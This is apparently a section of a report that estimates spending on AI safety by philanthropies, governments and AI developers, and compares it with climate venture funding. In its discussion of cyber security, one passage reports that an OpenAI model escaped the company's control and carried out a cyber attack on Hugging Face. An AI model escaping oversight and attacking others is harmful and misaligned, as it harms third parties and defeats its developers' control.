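Multi-year grants have a larger effect on yearly totals. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* gives the text of a three-year, $28.7 million grant to the research group FAR.AI, dated September 2025. Together with the three-year grant to BlueDot, that makes $54.3 million booked in 2025. Spread evenly, the two grants would provide $18.1 million a year, so about $36 million of the 2025 total, or a tenth of Coefficient's $351 million, is for later years. Among the 2026 grants, Redwood's covers two years, and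 Coefficient Giving has also committed $68 million to Epoch AI over three years. These two commitments total at least $138 million, but only about $58 million a year if spread evenly.

Coefficient's investments in companies could cause another kind of double counting. In October 2026, it said that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, would by default give away their entire stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation. One payment can therefore finance a safety company and produce a gift to a malaria charity, and someone adding up Coefficient's giving by cause could count it under both. The charity says Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

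A growth rate is reliable only if the figures for both years have the same scope. Coefficient's series goes from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026, a rise of at least 185% from 2025 to 2026. Manifund's table shows a rise of only 144% because its 2025 figure includes both funds, while its 2026 figure is close to Coefficient's narrower forecast. Technical safety grants grew faster than the wider category in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million.

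The forecast for 2026 has also changed a lot. In March, the CEO warned in a letter that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" this year, because staff might focus on building new organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, Coefficient expected its giving in the field to nearly triple, after committing $352 million in August alone. A count made in the spring could easily have been hundreds of millions of dollars too low.

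### The OpenAI Foundation's announced, approved and paid sums

The OpenAI Foundation has the second-largest entry in Manifund's table for 2026, but it has not published a list of the grants included. Manifund estimated $250 million after the foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", with more to come. That programme covers defences against biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of AI models, so some of the $130 million may fall outside AI safety research.

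The foundation has announced much larger sums. It pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience in October 2025, then said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion during the year across several programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $1 billion goal counts approved grant agreements, not payments. The foundation can announce funding before it has chosen recipients, but an agreement commits it to particular ones. By late September, it had paid out only about a quarter of the $750 million it had approved. By early December, it had approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026).

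All of these totals include a lot of money for other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million of grants for scientific datasets. The foundation has also promised $250 million to help workers and economies adjust to AI (The Insider, *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*). Manifund's estimate for safety is also $250 million, so someone searching quickly could mistake this programme for confirmation of that estimate. If both programmes are among the $815 million of commitments announced by late September, at most $440 million was left for everything else, including safety.

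The OpenAI Foundation has named recipients in other programmes. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026), for example, lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million. But Manifund found no list of AI resilience grants as of 1 November, and none seems to have appeared by early December. In October, the foundation's home page featured news about health data, voice technology and forecasts for farmers, but no resilience grantees. For now, the $250 million is a guess about grants that outsiders cannot check.

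Earlier years are easier to check. In 2024, the OpenAI nonprofit paid out about $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The Meridian Institute was running the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund at the time, so the $1 million probably appears again in that fund's grants. In 2025, the nonprofit's total giving rose to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Observer reports that $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through an initiative for community organisations. Manifund's figure of zero for safety grants that year is therefore about right, even though the foundation's assets were worth about $167 billion.

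Smaller funders also pay out less than they first announce. LTFF recommended $13.0 million in grants in the period covered by Bergal and colleagues, about $0.8 million more than it paid. SFF published its 2026 recommendations on 30 September and cut the total by about $1.4 million within two weeks. It also withdrew a recommendation for one researcher after objecting to his public statements.

### A range for each year

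The total for 2025 is about $506 million if we use Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of Manifund's figure for Coefficient and remove the AISTOF overlap. The high estimate is about $603 million, which includes all of Manifund's figures, up to $30 million for Astralis, and $7 million from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety nonprofit that Manifund mentions but leaves out of its table.

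The low estimate for 2026 needs more adjustments, mainly because several rows are targets.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Sum of Manifund's rows | 1,852 |
| Remove all possible overlaps | −50 |
| Count only the $130 million of OpenAI Foundation grants under way in June | −120 |
| Keep Macroscopic at its 2025 level, since its $100 million also covers animal welfare and other causes | −70 |
| Count only the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August | −40 |
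| Use the $25 million for AISTOF in Manifund's Trace database | −15 |
| Low estimate | 1,557 |

The high estimate is about $1.86 billion. It includes the original $1.852 billion plus money from two funders outside the table, FLI (at its 2025 level) and Mercor (a company that has promised $5 million for safety research). Coefficient expects to commit "over" $1 billion, so the true total could be somewhat higher. Overlaps account for a sixth of the difference between Manifund's sum and the low estimate. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about what the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic will fund.

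Both ends of the range still measure commitments. Safety organisations will probably spend much less than either figure in 2026, partly because many of the largest grants arrived in the second half of the year. A comparison with spending by AI companies should ideally use the grantees' own budgets, but nobody has published a complete set.

### The Trace database

Manifund's Trace database allows a more detailed count because it lists individual grants. On 1 November 2026, it held over 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders, compiled from funders' websites, American tax returns, recipients' disclosures and older lists of donations. It includes grants from UK AISI, a government body, so its $3.5 billion total is not purely philanthropic.

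Using many sources makes the database more complete, but one grant can appear in several of them. Trace draws on both SFF's records and a separate list of donations by Jaan Tallinn, the investor who has provided most of SFF's money. It also uses both FLI's website and its tax returns. Anyone who downloads the data should check for possible duplicates, meaning entries with the same recipient, similar amounts and nearby dates. Searching only for identical amounts can miss duplicates, because one source may round the amount or convert it from another currency.

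Some entries are estimates for funders that don't report their donations. Manifund calls these "our best guesses" and doesn't publish their share of the total, but anyone can calculate it from the downloadable data. For some funders, estimates make up most of the total. Trace lists $47 million for AISTOF over its lifetime, but only 9% of that, about $4 million, is itemised grants. For 2026, Trace estimates $25 million for AISTOF, while Manifund's own bulletin gives $40 million.

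AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. A sensible check would review the largest grants by hand and then a random sample of the rest, because mislabelling the $160 million Resolution grant would change the total about 17 times as much as mislabelling all 1,276 of BlueDot's grants, which come to $9.15 million. The ERA grant would be a good test case because its text is plainly about AI but its official category isn't.

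The running total is also a poor guide to how fast giving is growing. Trace listed $2.8 billion in grants when it launched in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. Even at the rate Manifund expects for 2026, funders would give only about $460 million in three months, so part of the $700 million increase probably came from adding older grants.

### Earlier estimates

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated about $40 million for 2019, but it counted only money from within the effective altruism movement and relied on Open Philanthropy's grants database. If both estimates are roughly right, spending must have grown substantially, because the 2019 figure is more than four times the 2017 figure despite its narrower scope. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put spending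 on reducing risks from AI at between $10 million and $50 million.

Unusual donations make the next few years hard to compare. FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, far more than the whole field was spending. Counting the gift as that year's safety funding would be a mistake, because FLI could hold the money for years and also spend it on other causes. FLI's grants page for 2025 lists only $7.08 million. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later grants. Trace uses an archived copy of the fund's website, so it may include some money that recipients later returned.

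Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, SFF about $30 million and LTFF perhaps $4 million, for a total of roughly $80 million. This total counts some money twice, since Open Philanthropy gave LTFF $3.1 million that year. Philanthropic funding seems to have grown at least sixfold between 2023 and 2025, although the 2025 figure includes more funders and more fieldbuilding. The $46 million figure should also be treated with caution, because Coefficient reports the same amount for technical safety alone in 2024, within a wider total of $168 million.

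### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting regranted money twice | One funder on the list is also a grantee of another |
| Counting one grant from two records | The same recipient has similar amounts on nearby dates, often under a donor and that donor's fund |
| Treating a multi-year grant as one year's money | The grant text gives a period, or a funder's total jumps while its grantees' budgets barely change |
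| Treating a promise as a payment | The source uses words such as "pledged" or "will invest" and names no recipients |
| Using a total for all causes | The funder also supports health, animals or climate, and the source gives no figure for AI alone |
| Treating a blank as zero | A funder has named grantees from a year in which it has no total |
| Assuming that a public database is complete | A search fails to find a large grant that the funder has announced |
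| Using an outdated copy of a database | The total for a past year differs between two visits |
| Measuring growth across a change of definition | The figures for the two years come from different documents or include different programmes |
| Trusting automatic labels | Similar grants to one organisation have different cause labels |
| Confusing assets with grants | The source describes what a foundation is worth, or the sum is many times its past giving |
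| Reporting a forecast as a result | The year hasn't ended, or the source says "on track" or "aim" |

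## Counting safety spending by governments and AI companies

The philanthropic totals leave out spending by governments and AI developers. Government spending is easier to find than company spending. The British and American institutes that test frontier models had combined planned budgets of roughly $90–95 million for 2026, which is 5–6% of what philanthropists expect to commit this year. No major developer appears to publish a yearly safety budget, so any company figure is an estimate from indirect evidence and can vary severalfold depending on what counts as safety work.

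### Government institutes

The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), allotted UK AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. British financial years start in April, so calendar 2026 contains three months at the higher rate and nine at the lower, or about £61.5 million. DSIT expected the money to "maintain current operations", although a flat £60 million buys a little less each year as prices rise. It also warned that actual spending may differ from these figures.

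HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October but did not say what period it would cover. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. If it all went to a single year, that year's budget would be £180 million.

The same Budget shows how much a government total can depend on how spending is labelled. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, counts more than £415 million for "AI security initiatives".

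| Item in the 2026 Budget | £ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats, partly with AI, and developing medical countermeasures |
| UK AISI | 120 | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | 60 | Using AI agents to defend against cyber attacks |
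| Total | 415 | |

Only UK AISI's £120 million is mainly for making advanced AI safe. The other £295 million mostly buys defences against particular threats, and much of it is domain application. A count of AI safety research shouldn't include the £295 million, but a count of all spending that protects society from AI reasonably could, because some of those threats may come from people using AI.

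Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) mentions another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This is closer to AI safety than most items on techUK's list, though it seems to be more for incident response than research. The Budget also had £154 million for cyber defences, which may already include the two cyber projects in the table.

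In the United States, published budget figures for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing frontier models, range from $10 million to $15 million. Members of Congress put its 2026 funding at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put it at $11.0 million in *Budget updates and discussion* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. The lowest figure is what Congress set aside, and the others may include money that NIST moved from elsewhere or carried over.

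The choice of CAISI funding figure affects international comparisons. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That fits IFP's figure of $15 million for CAISI, since UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound (the rate for all conversions below), or 5.9 times as much. With the $10 million figure, the ratio would be nearly nine.

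Several larger figures for CAISI are proposals or estimates of need, not its current budget. NIST's request for the 2027 fiscal year would raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because he couldn't yet say exactly what CAISI would require. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million.

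The European Union's AI Office started in 2024 with a reported €46.5 million, moved from existing budgets. It enforces the EU's AI Act, so much of its work is regulation. Canada's institute started the same year with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. Part of that goes to researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and part to government projects at the National Research Council. Japan's institute is part of a larger agency for information technology and works with several ministries, so its own budget line could leave out staff whom other bodies pay.

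### Separating research from testing and regulation

Enforcing rules isn't research, so the count should exclude the AI Office's spending on supervising companies. Testing is harder to classify because evaluation is part of AI safety research. One could count developing a test as research and running it on each new model as a service.

The budgets can't be split that way. DSIT lists all of UK AISI's money as research and development, but the institute has also tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. It also builds Inspect, a free software platform that outside researchers use for their own evaluations. The institute has just over 100 technical staff. If each cost £200,000 a year, an invented but fairly generous figure, they would account for about £20 million of the £66 million. Computing, other staff, grants and overheads would make up the rest.

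CAISI needs a larger deduction because its focus areas include encouraging the use of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China, as well as secure deployment (NIST, 2026). Counting its full $10 million as safety research is therefore generous. But Congress gave NIST $55 million in total for AI research and measurement, and some of the $45 million outside CAISI may pay for relevant work on testing and interpretability. An American count could therefore start from either $10 million or $55 million.

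Research grants are easier to identify. UK AISI runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI also runs a much larger programme for alignment.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New backers added £12 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. The winners came from only eight countries, as the British government noted in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard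 AI development*.

About one applicant in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was roughly £450,000. The low success rate is some evidence that researchers could use more money, but little evidence of how good the other 740 proposals were. UK AISI rejected most of them before asking for a full application.

Even here, safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are using their grant to study a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will want it for reasons unrelated to safety. The whole grant still counts as safety spending because of its stated purpose.

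Adding the £27 million to other totals risks counting some money twice, because some of its backers appear in other counts. UK AISI and the Canadian and Australian institutes have their own budgets, and two of the philanthropies, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, have rows in Manifund's table. Only OpenAI's contribution has a published amount, so outsiders can't subtract the others. A count of grants that researchers receive should therefore include the full £27 million, but a count of what funders spend should leave it out, because each backer's own budget presumably already includes its share.

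The £27 million is also not a yearly figure. According to the February announcement, applications for a second round would open in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to run other academic grant schemes.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. It works with CAISI and pays for university-led research on interpretability, control (preventing a system from causing harm even if it is trying to cause it), robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and assurance (evidence that a system is safe enough to rely on). According to Manifund, its second call offered American universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million, with abstracts due on 6 November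 2026.

AI Forge awards are large for the field. The Alignment Project capped its awards at £1 million, or about $1.33 million. Seven AI Forge awards would total $10.5 million, more than Congress set aside for CAISI in 2026. DARPA and the NSF probably supply most of the money, so a count based only on CAISI's budget could miss a programme larger than that budget.

The total is uncertain because the number of awards isn't public. Abstracts are an early stage of the application process, and universities will probably receive most of the second round's money in 2027. Universities also add a charge for buildings and administration. If that charge were 50% of a project's direct cost, a $1.5 million award would leave $1 million for the research. Private funders often cap such charges, so equal grants from a public agency and a foundation can buy different amounts of work.

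### What the developers disclose

AI developers publish a lot about safety and almost nothing about what they spend on it. Their safety frameworks set out what they will do when models become dangerously capable, and the system cards that accompany new models report test results, but neither normally includes a budget.

| Developer | Public financial information | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | R&D expense of $19.2 billion in 2025; £5.6 million for the Alignment Project | Safety's share of the R&D expense |
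| Anthropic | Computing bill of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 | How it divides the computing; its contribution to the Alignment Project |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a joint call for research on multi-agent safety, worth up to $10 million across five funders | Its share of the call; its own research costs |
| Meta and xAI | Accounts for much larger businesses | Any separate figure for safety research |

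Anthropic's stock-market filing doesn't list safety spending separately either, though it was the best chance so far of getting a real figure, since companies must tell investors a great deal about their costs.

Grants to outsiders are the easiest company safety spending to verify, but they are small. OpenAI's £5.6 million grant (about $7.4 million) equaled 0.04% of its 2025 R&D expense. The companies' joint AI Safety Fund, which also includes philanthropic money, is worth just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Counting only grants would miss nearly all company safety spending, because developers do most of their safety research themselves.

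System cards, by contrast, can lead readers to overestimate companies' safety spending. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. British taxpayers paid for that testing, but an estimate based on the length of the system cards would count it as company spending.

FLI's AI Safety Index grades developers on published evidence and their answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+. The grades are useful for comparing policies, but we can't tell from them whether the two companies spend similar amounts. A cheap policy, such as protecting whistleblowers, may improve a grade more than an expensive research project.

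### Estimating from staff, papers and computing

Without budget figures, we have to use proxies, which produce very different estimates. The most common proxy is team size. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in 2024 that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of highly capable future systems, and that only about 16 remained. If each person cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), spending on them would have fallen from $30 million to $16 million a year.

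That estimate leaves out computing, which can cost more than the people. It also misses engineers in other teams who do some safety work. If staff move from a safety team to one that trains models, the count can fall even though their research hasn't changed. The estimate is too high when it includes employees with "safety" in their job titles who spend most of the day on spam or customer complaints.

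Published papers are easier to check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year. If each paper cost $500,000 to $2 million, which is again an invented range, the three companies together would have spent about $15–62 million a year. But companies keep some safety work secret because it would help attackers or competitors, and work such as monitoring a live product may never become a paper. A company that publishes freely will therefore appear to spend more than one that doesn't. The cost of a paper also varies widely, since a theoretical argument may need no computing and an experiment on a frontier model may need a great deal.

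The share of computing used for safety captures that cost, but it undercounts research that relies mainly on people's thinking. It also depends heavily on which computing jobs the company labels as safety. OpenAI is the only major developer to have promised a specific share, and its promise shows that a percentage means little unless the company defines what counts as safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

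In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI said that over the next four years the effort would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date.

The promise can be read in two ways. In the narrow reading, OpenAI set aside a fifth of the computing it had in mid-2023. If that computing was worth $2 billion (an invented figure), the team would get $400 million over four years, or $100 million a year. OpenAI was spending around $5 billion a year on research computing by 2024, so the team's share would have been 2%. In the broad reading, the team would get a fifth of each year's computing. In 2024 that would have been $1 billion, about six times everything Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

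Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get computing power for its research. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to 20%. These accounts came partly from people who had left unhappily, but they are consistent, and OpenAI has not published usage records that would contradict them.

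Several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that summer that the company had promised at least 20% of its computing to safety over multiple years, and that it had always intended this for safety efforts across the company rather than one team. Chief executive Sam Altman made the same point on social media.

That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the figure as part of the new team's resources. It also makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count safety efforts across the company, including monitoring and perhaps some instruction training. It gave no list of what qualifies. OpenAI may have kept the promise under the later definition but broken it under the earlier one. Outsiders can't test the later version, so no count should include the 20% as spending.

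Sutskever went on to co-found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which is also hard to classify. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to new chips that would increase SSI's computing tenfold. SSI describes its research as a route to AI that is both powerful and robustly aligned. Classifying companies by their stated missions would put all of this money under safety. It is probably better to leave the money out, or report it separately, until SSI publishes enough to show how it divides its work.

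### One company, several answers

A developer's safety spending depends on which work is classified as safety. For example, a hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on R&D. It spends $150 million on alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, $150 million on monitoring how people use its models, $200 million on cyber security and $500 million on instruction training.

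| What counts as safety | Total ($ million) | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests | 150 | 1.5% |
| The same, plus monitoring | 300 | 3% |
| The same, plus cyber security | 500 | 5% |
| The same, plus instruction training | 1,000 | 10% |

The company can truthfully claim to spend 10% of its R&D budget on safety, and a critic using the same accounts can truthfully claim that it spends 1.5%. Subtracting safety from R&D to get capabilities spending gives a capabilities-to-safety ratio of 9 to 1 with the company's figure and about 66 to 1 with the critic's.

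Routine training to follow instructions counts as frontier AI spending because a company that cared only about profit would do it anyway. By the same test, monitoring is partly frontier AI spending and partly safety spending. A profit-seeking company would look for stolen credit cards and for customers who resell access, but it would have less reason to look for people asking about biological weapons unless it feared lawsuits or regulation.

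Cyber security used to be fairly easy to exclude from safety spending because it mostly kept thieves out. In July 2026, according to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of one of its models, which had carried out a cyber attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Security that keeps a company's own model from attacking other people is AI safety work, even if the same engineers build it with the same tools they use to keep thieves out. A company could divide such spending by the threat each project addresses, but outsiders rarely have the information to do so.

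A weakness of the test is that more safety work becomes profitable as customers and governments demand safer models, so a strict count, which excludes profitable work, would show safety spending falling while the work increased. The best remedy is to publish the components and let readers add them up. For the invented company, that means giving all four amounts and the total under each definition. Anyone studying real companies has to ask them for the amounts, because these can't be worked out from proxies.

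### Computing given in kind

In October 2026, NVIDIA promised British researchers computing valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Only the yearly figure is comparable to a yearly budget.

Some of this funding may not go to safety research. Most of it will support Britain's wider safety and security community, and the rest will go to three university groups. One group, led by University College London, is exploring new open-source AI designs, and another, led by Oxford, is developing ways for AI systems to learn and adapt. Both projects could improve AI capabilities. Excluding all three university groups would still leave more than $25 million a year.

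The next step is to decide whose point of view the valuation should take. To use invented percentages, suppose supplying the computing costs NVIDIA 40% of the market price, and researchers would pay only 50% of the market price from their own budgets.

| Question | Method | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing do researchers get? | Market price | 50 |
| How much does NVIDIA give up? | Cost of supply | 20 |
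| How much cash would be as useful to the researchers? | What they would have paid | 25 |

Market price is the right measure for comparing the gift with a developer's computing bill, because developers also pay roughly market prices. The cash equivalent is better for comparing the gift with grants. A research group short of staff may benefit less from $1 million of computing than from a much smaller grant, while a group with a large experiment ready to run might value the computing at its full price.

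Researchers will get access through British cloud companies that rent out NVIDIA's chips, so the gift's cost to NVIDIA depends on what it pays those companies. At the normal rate, it would cost nearly the full $50 million a year, although some of that money may return to NVIDIA as orders for more chips. The cost would be lower if the companies have idle machines and accept a lower rate.

Prices also change over five years. At $3 an hour for one chip (another invented price), $50 million buys about 16.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 1,900 chips running all year. If the price halves, the same sum buys twice as many hours. But if NVIDIA fixes the number of hours, computing worth $50 million in the first year could be worth $25 million in a later one. A record of chip-hours delivered, with the type of chip, would be more useful than the headline value. It would also show how much of the allowance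 researchers used.

A purchase from another company gives a more reliable price. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, has paid the cloud company CoreWeave about $108.3 million for computing to donate to universities and nonprofits, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research*. But CoreWeave has close business ties with NVIDIA, so an unconnected buyer may have paid a different price.

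Credits for using AI models need similar care. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million of them to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million the government is spending on it. The £200 million is a maximum, and credits that nobody uses cost the companies nothing. The cost of the credits the lab uses depends on whether the companies have spare computing capacity. Anthropic has been unable to meet all its customers' demand, so each free request may displace a paid one. If it does, the list price is a fair measure of what the company gives up. If a company has spare capacity, the request costs it little more than the electricity.

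In-kind gifts should have their own column, with the valuation method beside each figure. Adding NVIDIA's gift to UK AISI's £60 million budget would raise the British total by more than 60% if the gift were valued at market price, but by 25% if it were valued at the hypothetical cost of supply.

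## Counting money for climate, and testing whether AI draws it away

Estimates differ on whether venture capital for climate and energy start-ups rose by 8% in 2025, fell by 10% or hardly changed. The 10% fall matters most here because the IEA attributes part of it to AI companies competing for the same investors. If the IEA is right, part of the funding gap between frontier AI and climate work comes from investors moving money from climate to AI.

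"Climate funding" can mean three different sums. The first is money for climate technology such as batteries, reactors and heat pumps, most of which contain no AI. The second is money for AI applied to climate problems, which is much smaller and is the only one of the three that funds a domain application. The third is money that investors put into clean power because AI data centres need electricity.

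One company can belong to several of these groups. X-energy raised $700 million in 2025 to develop a small nuclear reactor, which is climate technology that data-centre operators want but is not an application of AI. KoBold Metals, which raised about $535 million, uses AI to look for copper and lithium for wiring and batteries, so it is both climate technology and applied AI. Crusoe raised $1.4 billion for low-carbon data centres. Some climate counts include it, and a count of AI infrastructure might too, which would put the same $1.4 billion on both sides of a comparison.

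### Four counts of the same year

The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) gives $27 billion, the lowest of the three figures people usually quote. The research firm Sightline, now Currence, counted $40.5 billion, according to *$40.5bn and 8% uptick as power demand drives ’25 investment* (2026) in its newsletter, CTVC. The data company PitchBook counted $42.2 billion, as MacDonagh (2026) reports in *Q4 2025 Climate Tech VC Trends*. A fourth count, from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, is useful because it separates out government grants (Fritz and Mitterrutzner, *Nuclear and storage top venture capital energy picks*, 2026).

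| Count | 2025 ($ billion) | Change from 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 27.0 | −10% | Energy start-ups developing their own technology; no grants or loans |
| Oliver Wyman | 24.5 | −16% | Energy start-ups, including public grants |
| Sightline | 40.5 | +8% | Climate technology, including transport, buildings, food and land use; deals announced by 11 December |
| PitchBook | 42.2 | −1% | Climate technology in ten segments, including food, land use and buildings |

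PitchBook's total for 2025 is about $15 billion higher than the IEA's. Some of the gap comes from food and farming. PitchBook's two segments for them came to $1.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or 8.5% of the sum of all ten segments, and the same share of the full year's total would be about $3.6 billion. Crusoe's deal explains another $1.4 billion. The IEA can't have included it, because the largest deal in its data was a $1 billion round for Base Power, a home battery company. The IEA also uses 2024 dollars, which lowers its 2025 figure by a few per cent. That leaves roughly $9 billion to be explained by the IEA's exclusion of start-ups that raise money to install other companies' technology, other differences of definition and the use of different databases.

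Adding up PitchBook's segments overstates the total because some companies belong to two segments. In that quarter, the segments came to $14.1 billion, but the total was $12.6 billion. PitchBook lists Green Energy Origin, for example, under both grid infrastructure and low-carbon mobility.

Definitions affect the trend as well. Sightline's energy category grew by 31% to $14.4 billion in the same year that the IEA's energy total fell by 10%. The IEA counts electric vehicles, their batteries and energy-saving industrial processes as energy, while Sightline has a separate category for transport. Both figures can be right, and either could appear in a headline about "energy start-ups".

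Revisions can reverse small changes in annual totals. Three months after PitchBook reported the 1% fall, *Q1 2026 Climate Tech VC Trends* (MacDonagh and Allaway, 2026) put 2024 at $42.0 billion and 2025 at $43.3 billion, a rise of 3%. Totals also depend on cut-off dates. Sightline's total missed a $1 billion round for Kraken, which makes software for utilities, because the round came after the 11 December cut-off. PitchBook counts it in the first quarter of 2026.

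The sources agree more closely on the number of deals than on the total invested. Deals fell by 18% in Sightline's count, 24% in Oliver Wyman's and 27% in PitchBook's (24% after the revision). The IEA found that 700 energy start-ups raised money in 2025, down from an average of 1,000 in the previous three years.

### Public research and the first half of 2026

Governments spend about twice as much on energy research as venture investors put into energy start-ups. The IEA estimates that public spending, including demonstration projects, fell 2% to $55 billion in 2025. About 78% of the 2024 spending went to low-emission technologies. The 2% fall is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. The European Union's figure for 2023 rose from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion after the European Commission sent fuller records. The United States has submitted no official figures for any year since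 2016, so the IEA estimates them from public sources.

Companies spent even more on energy research, over $160 billion in 2024. More than half of that came from the car industry, where the IEA assumes two-fifths of all research is about energy. Adding the corporate and public figures could count some money twice, because both may include Chinese state-owned companies.

None of these figures covers the cost of building power stations and grids. Investment in electricity supply and infrastructure will reach nearly $1.6 trillion in 2026, according to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026). That investment includes some fossil-fuel plants, but it is more comparable to technology companies' capital spending than venture capital is, because both are spending on long-lived equipment.

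CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026) reports that Currence counted $26.1 billion of climate venture capital for the first half of 2026, up 55% on a year earlier. Developers of low-carbon data centres raised 34% of it. A year earlier their share was 3%, according to ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026). We can use the two shares to work out how funding for all other climate companies changed.

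| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon data centres | 0.5 | 8.9 | +8.4 |
| All other climate technology | 16.3 | 17.2 | +0.9 |
| Total | 16.8 | 26.1 | +9.3 |

Data-centre developers therefore account for about 90% of the increase, and the rest of the field grew by about 5%. Two deals, DayOne's $4.5 billion and Nscale's $2 billion, make up most of the data-centre money. A low-carbon data centre may well produce fewer emissions than one running on gas, but its purpose is to provide computing, so it seems better to leave these developers out of the climate figure when comparing it with AI funding.

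Net Zero Insights' *What H1 2026 Reveals About the Climate Tech Market* (2026) gives a total of $41.3 billion for the same six months. It discusses debt as well as equity, so loans probably explain much of the difference. The choice of base period can also reverse a trend. Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) reports that growth equity, which goes to more established start-ups, came to $3.1 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.9 billion in the previous six months. Currence reports an 18% fall from the first half of 2025, to $3.6 billion.

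### AI applied to climate problems

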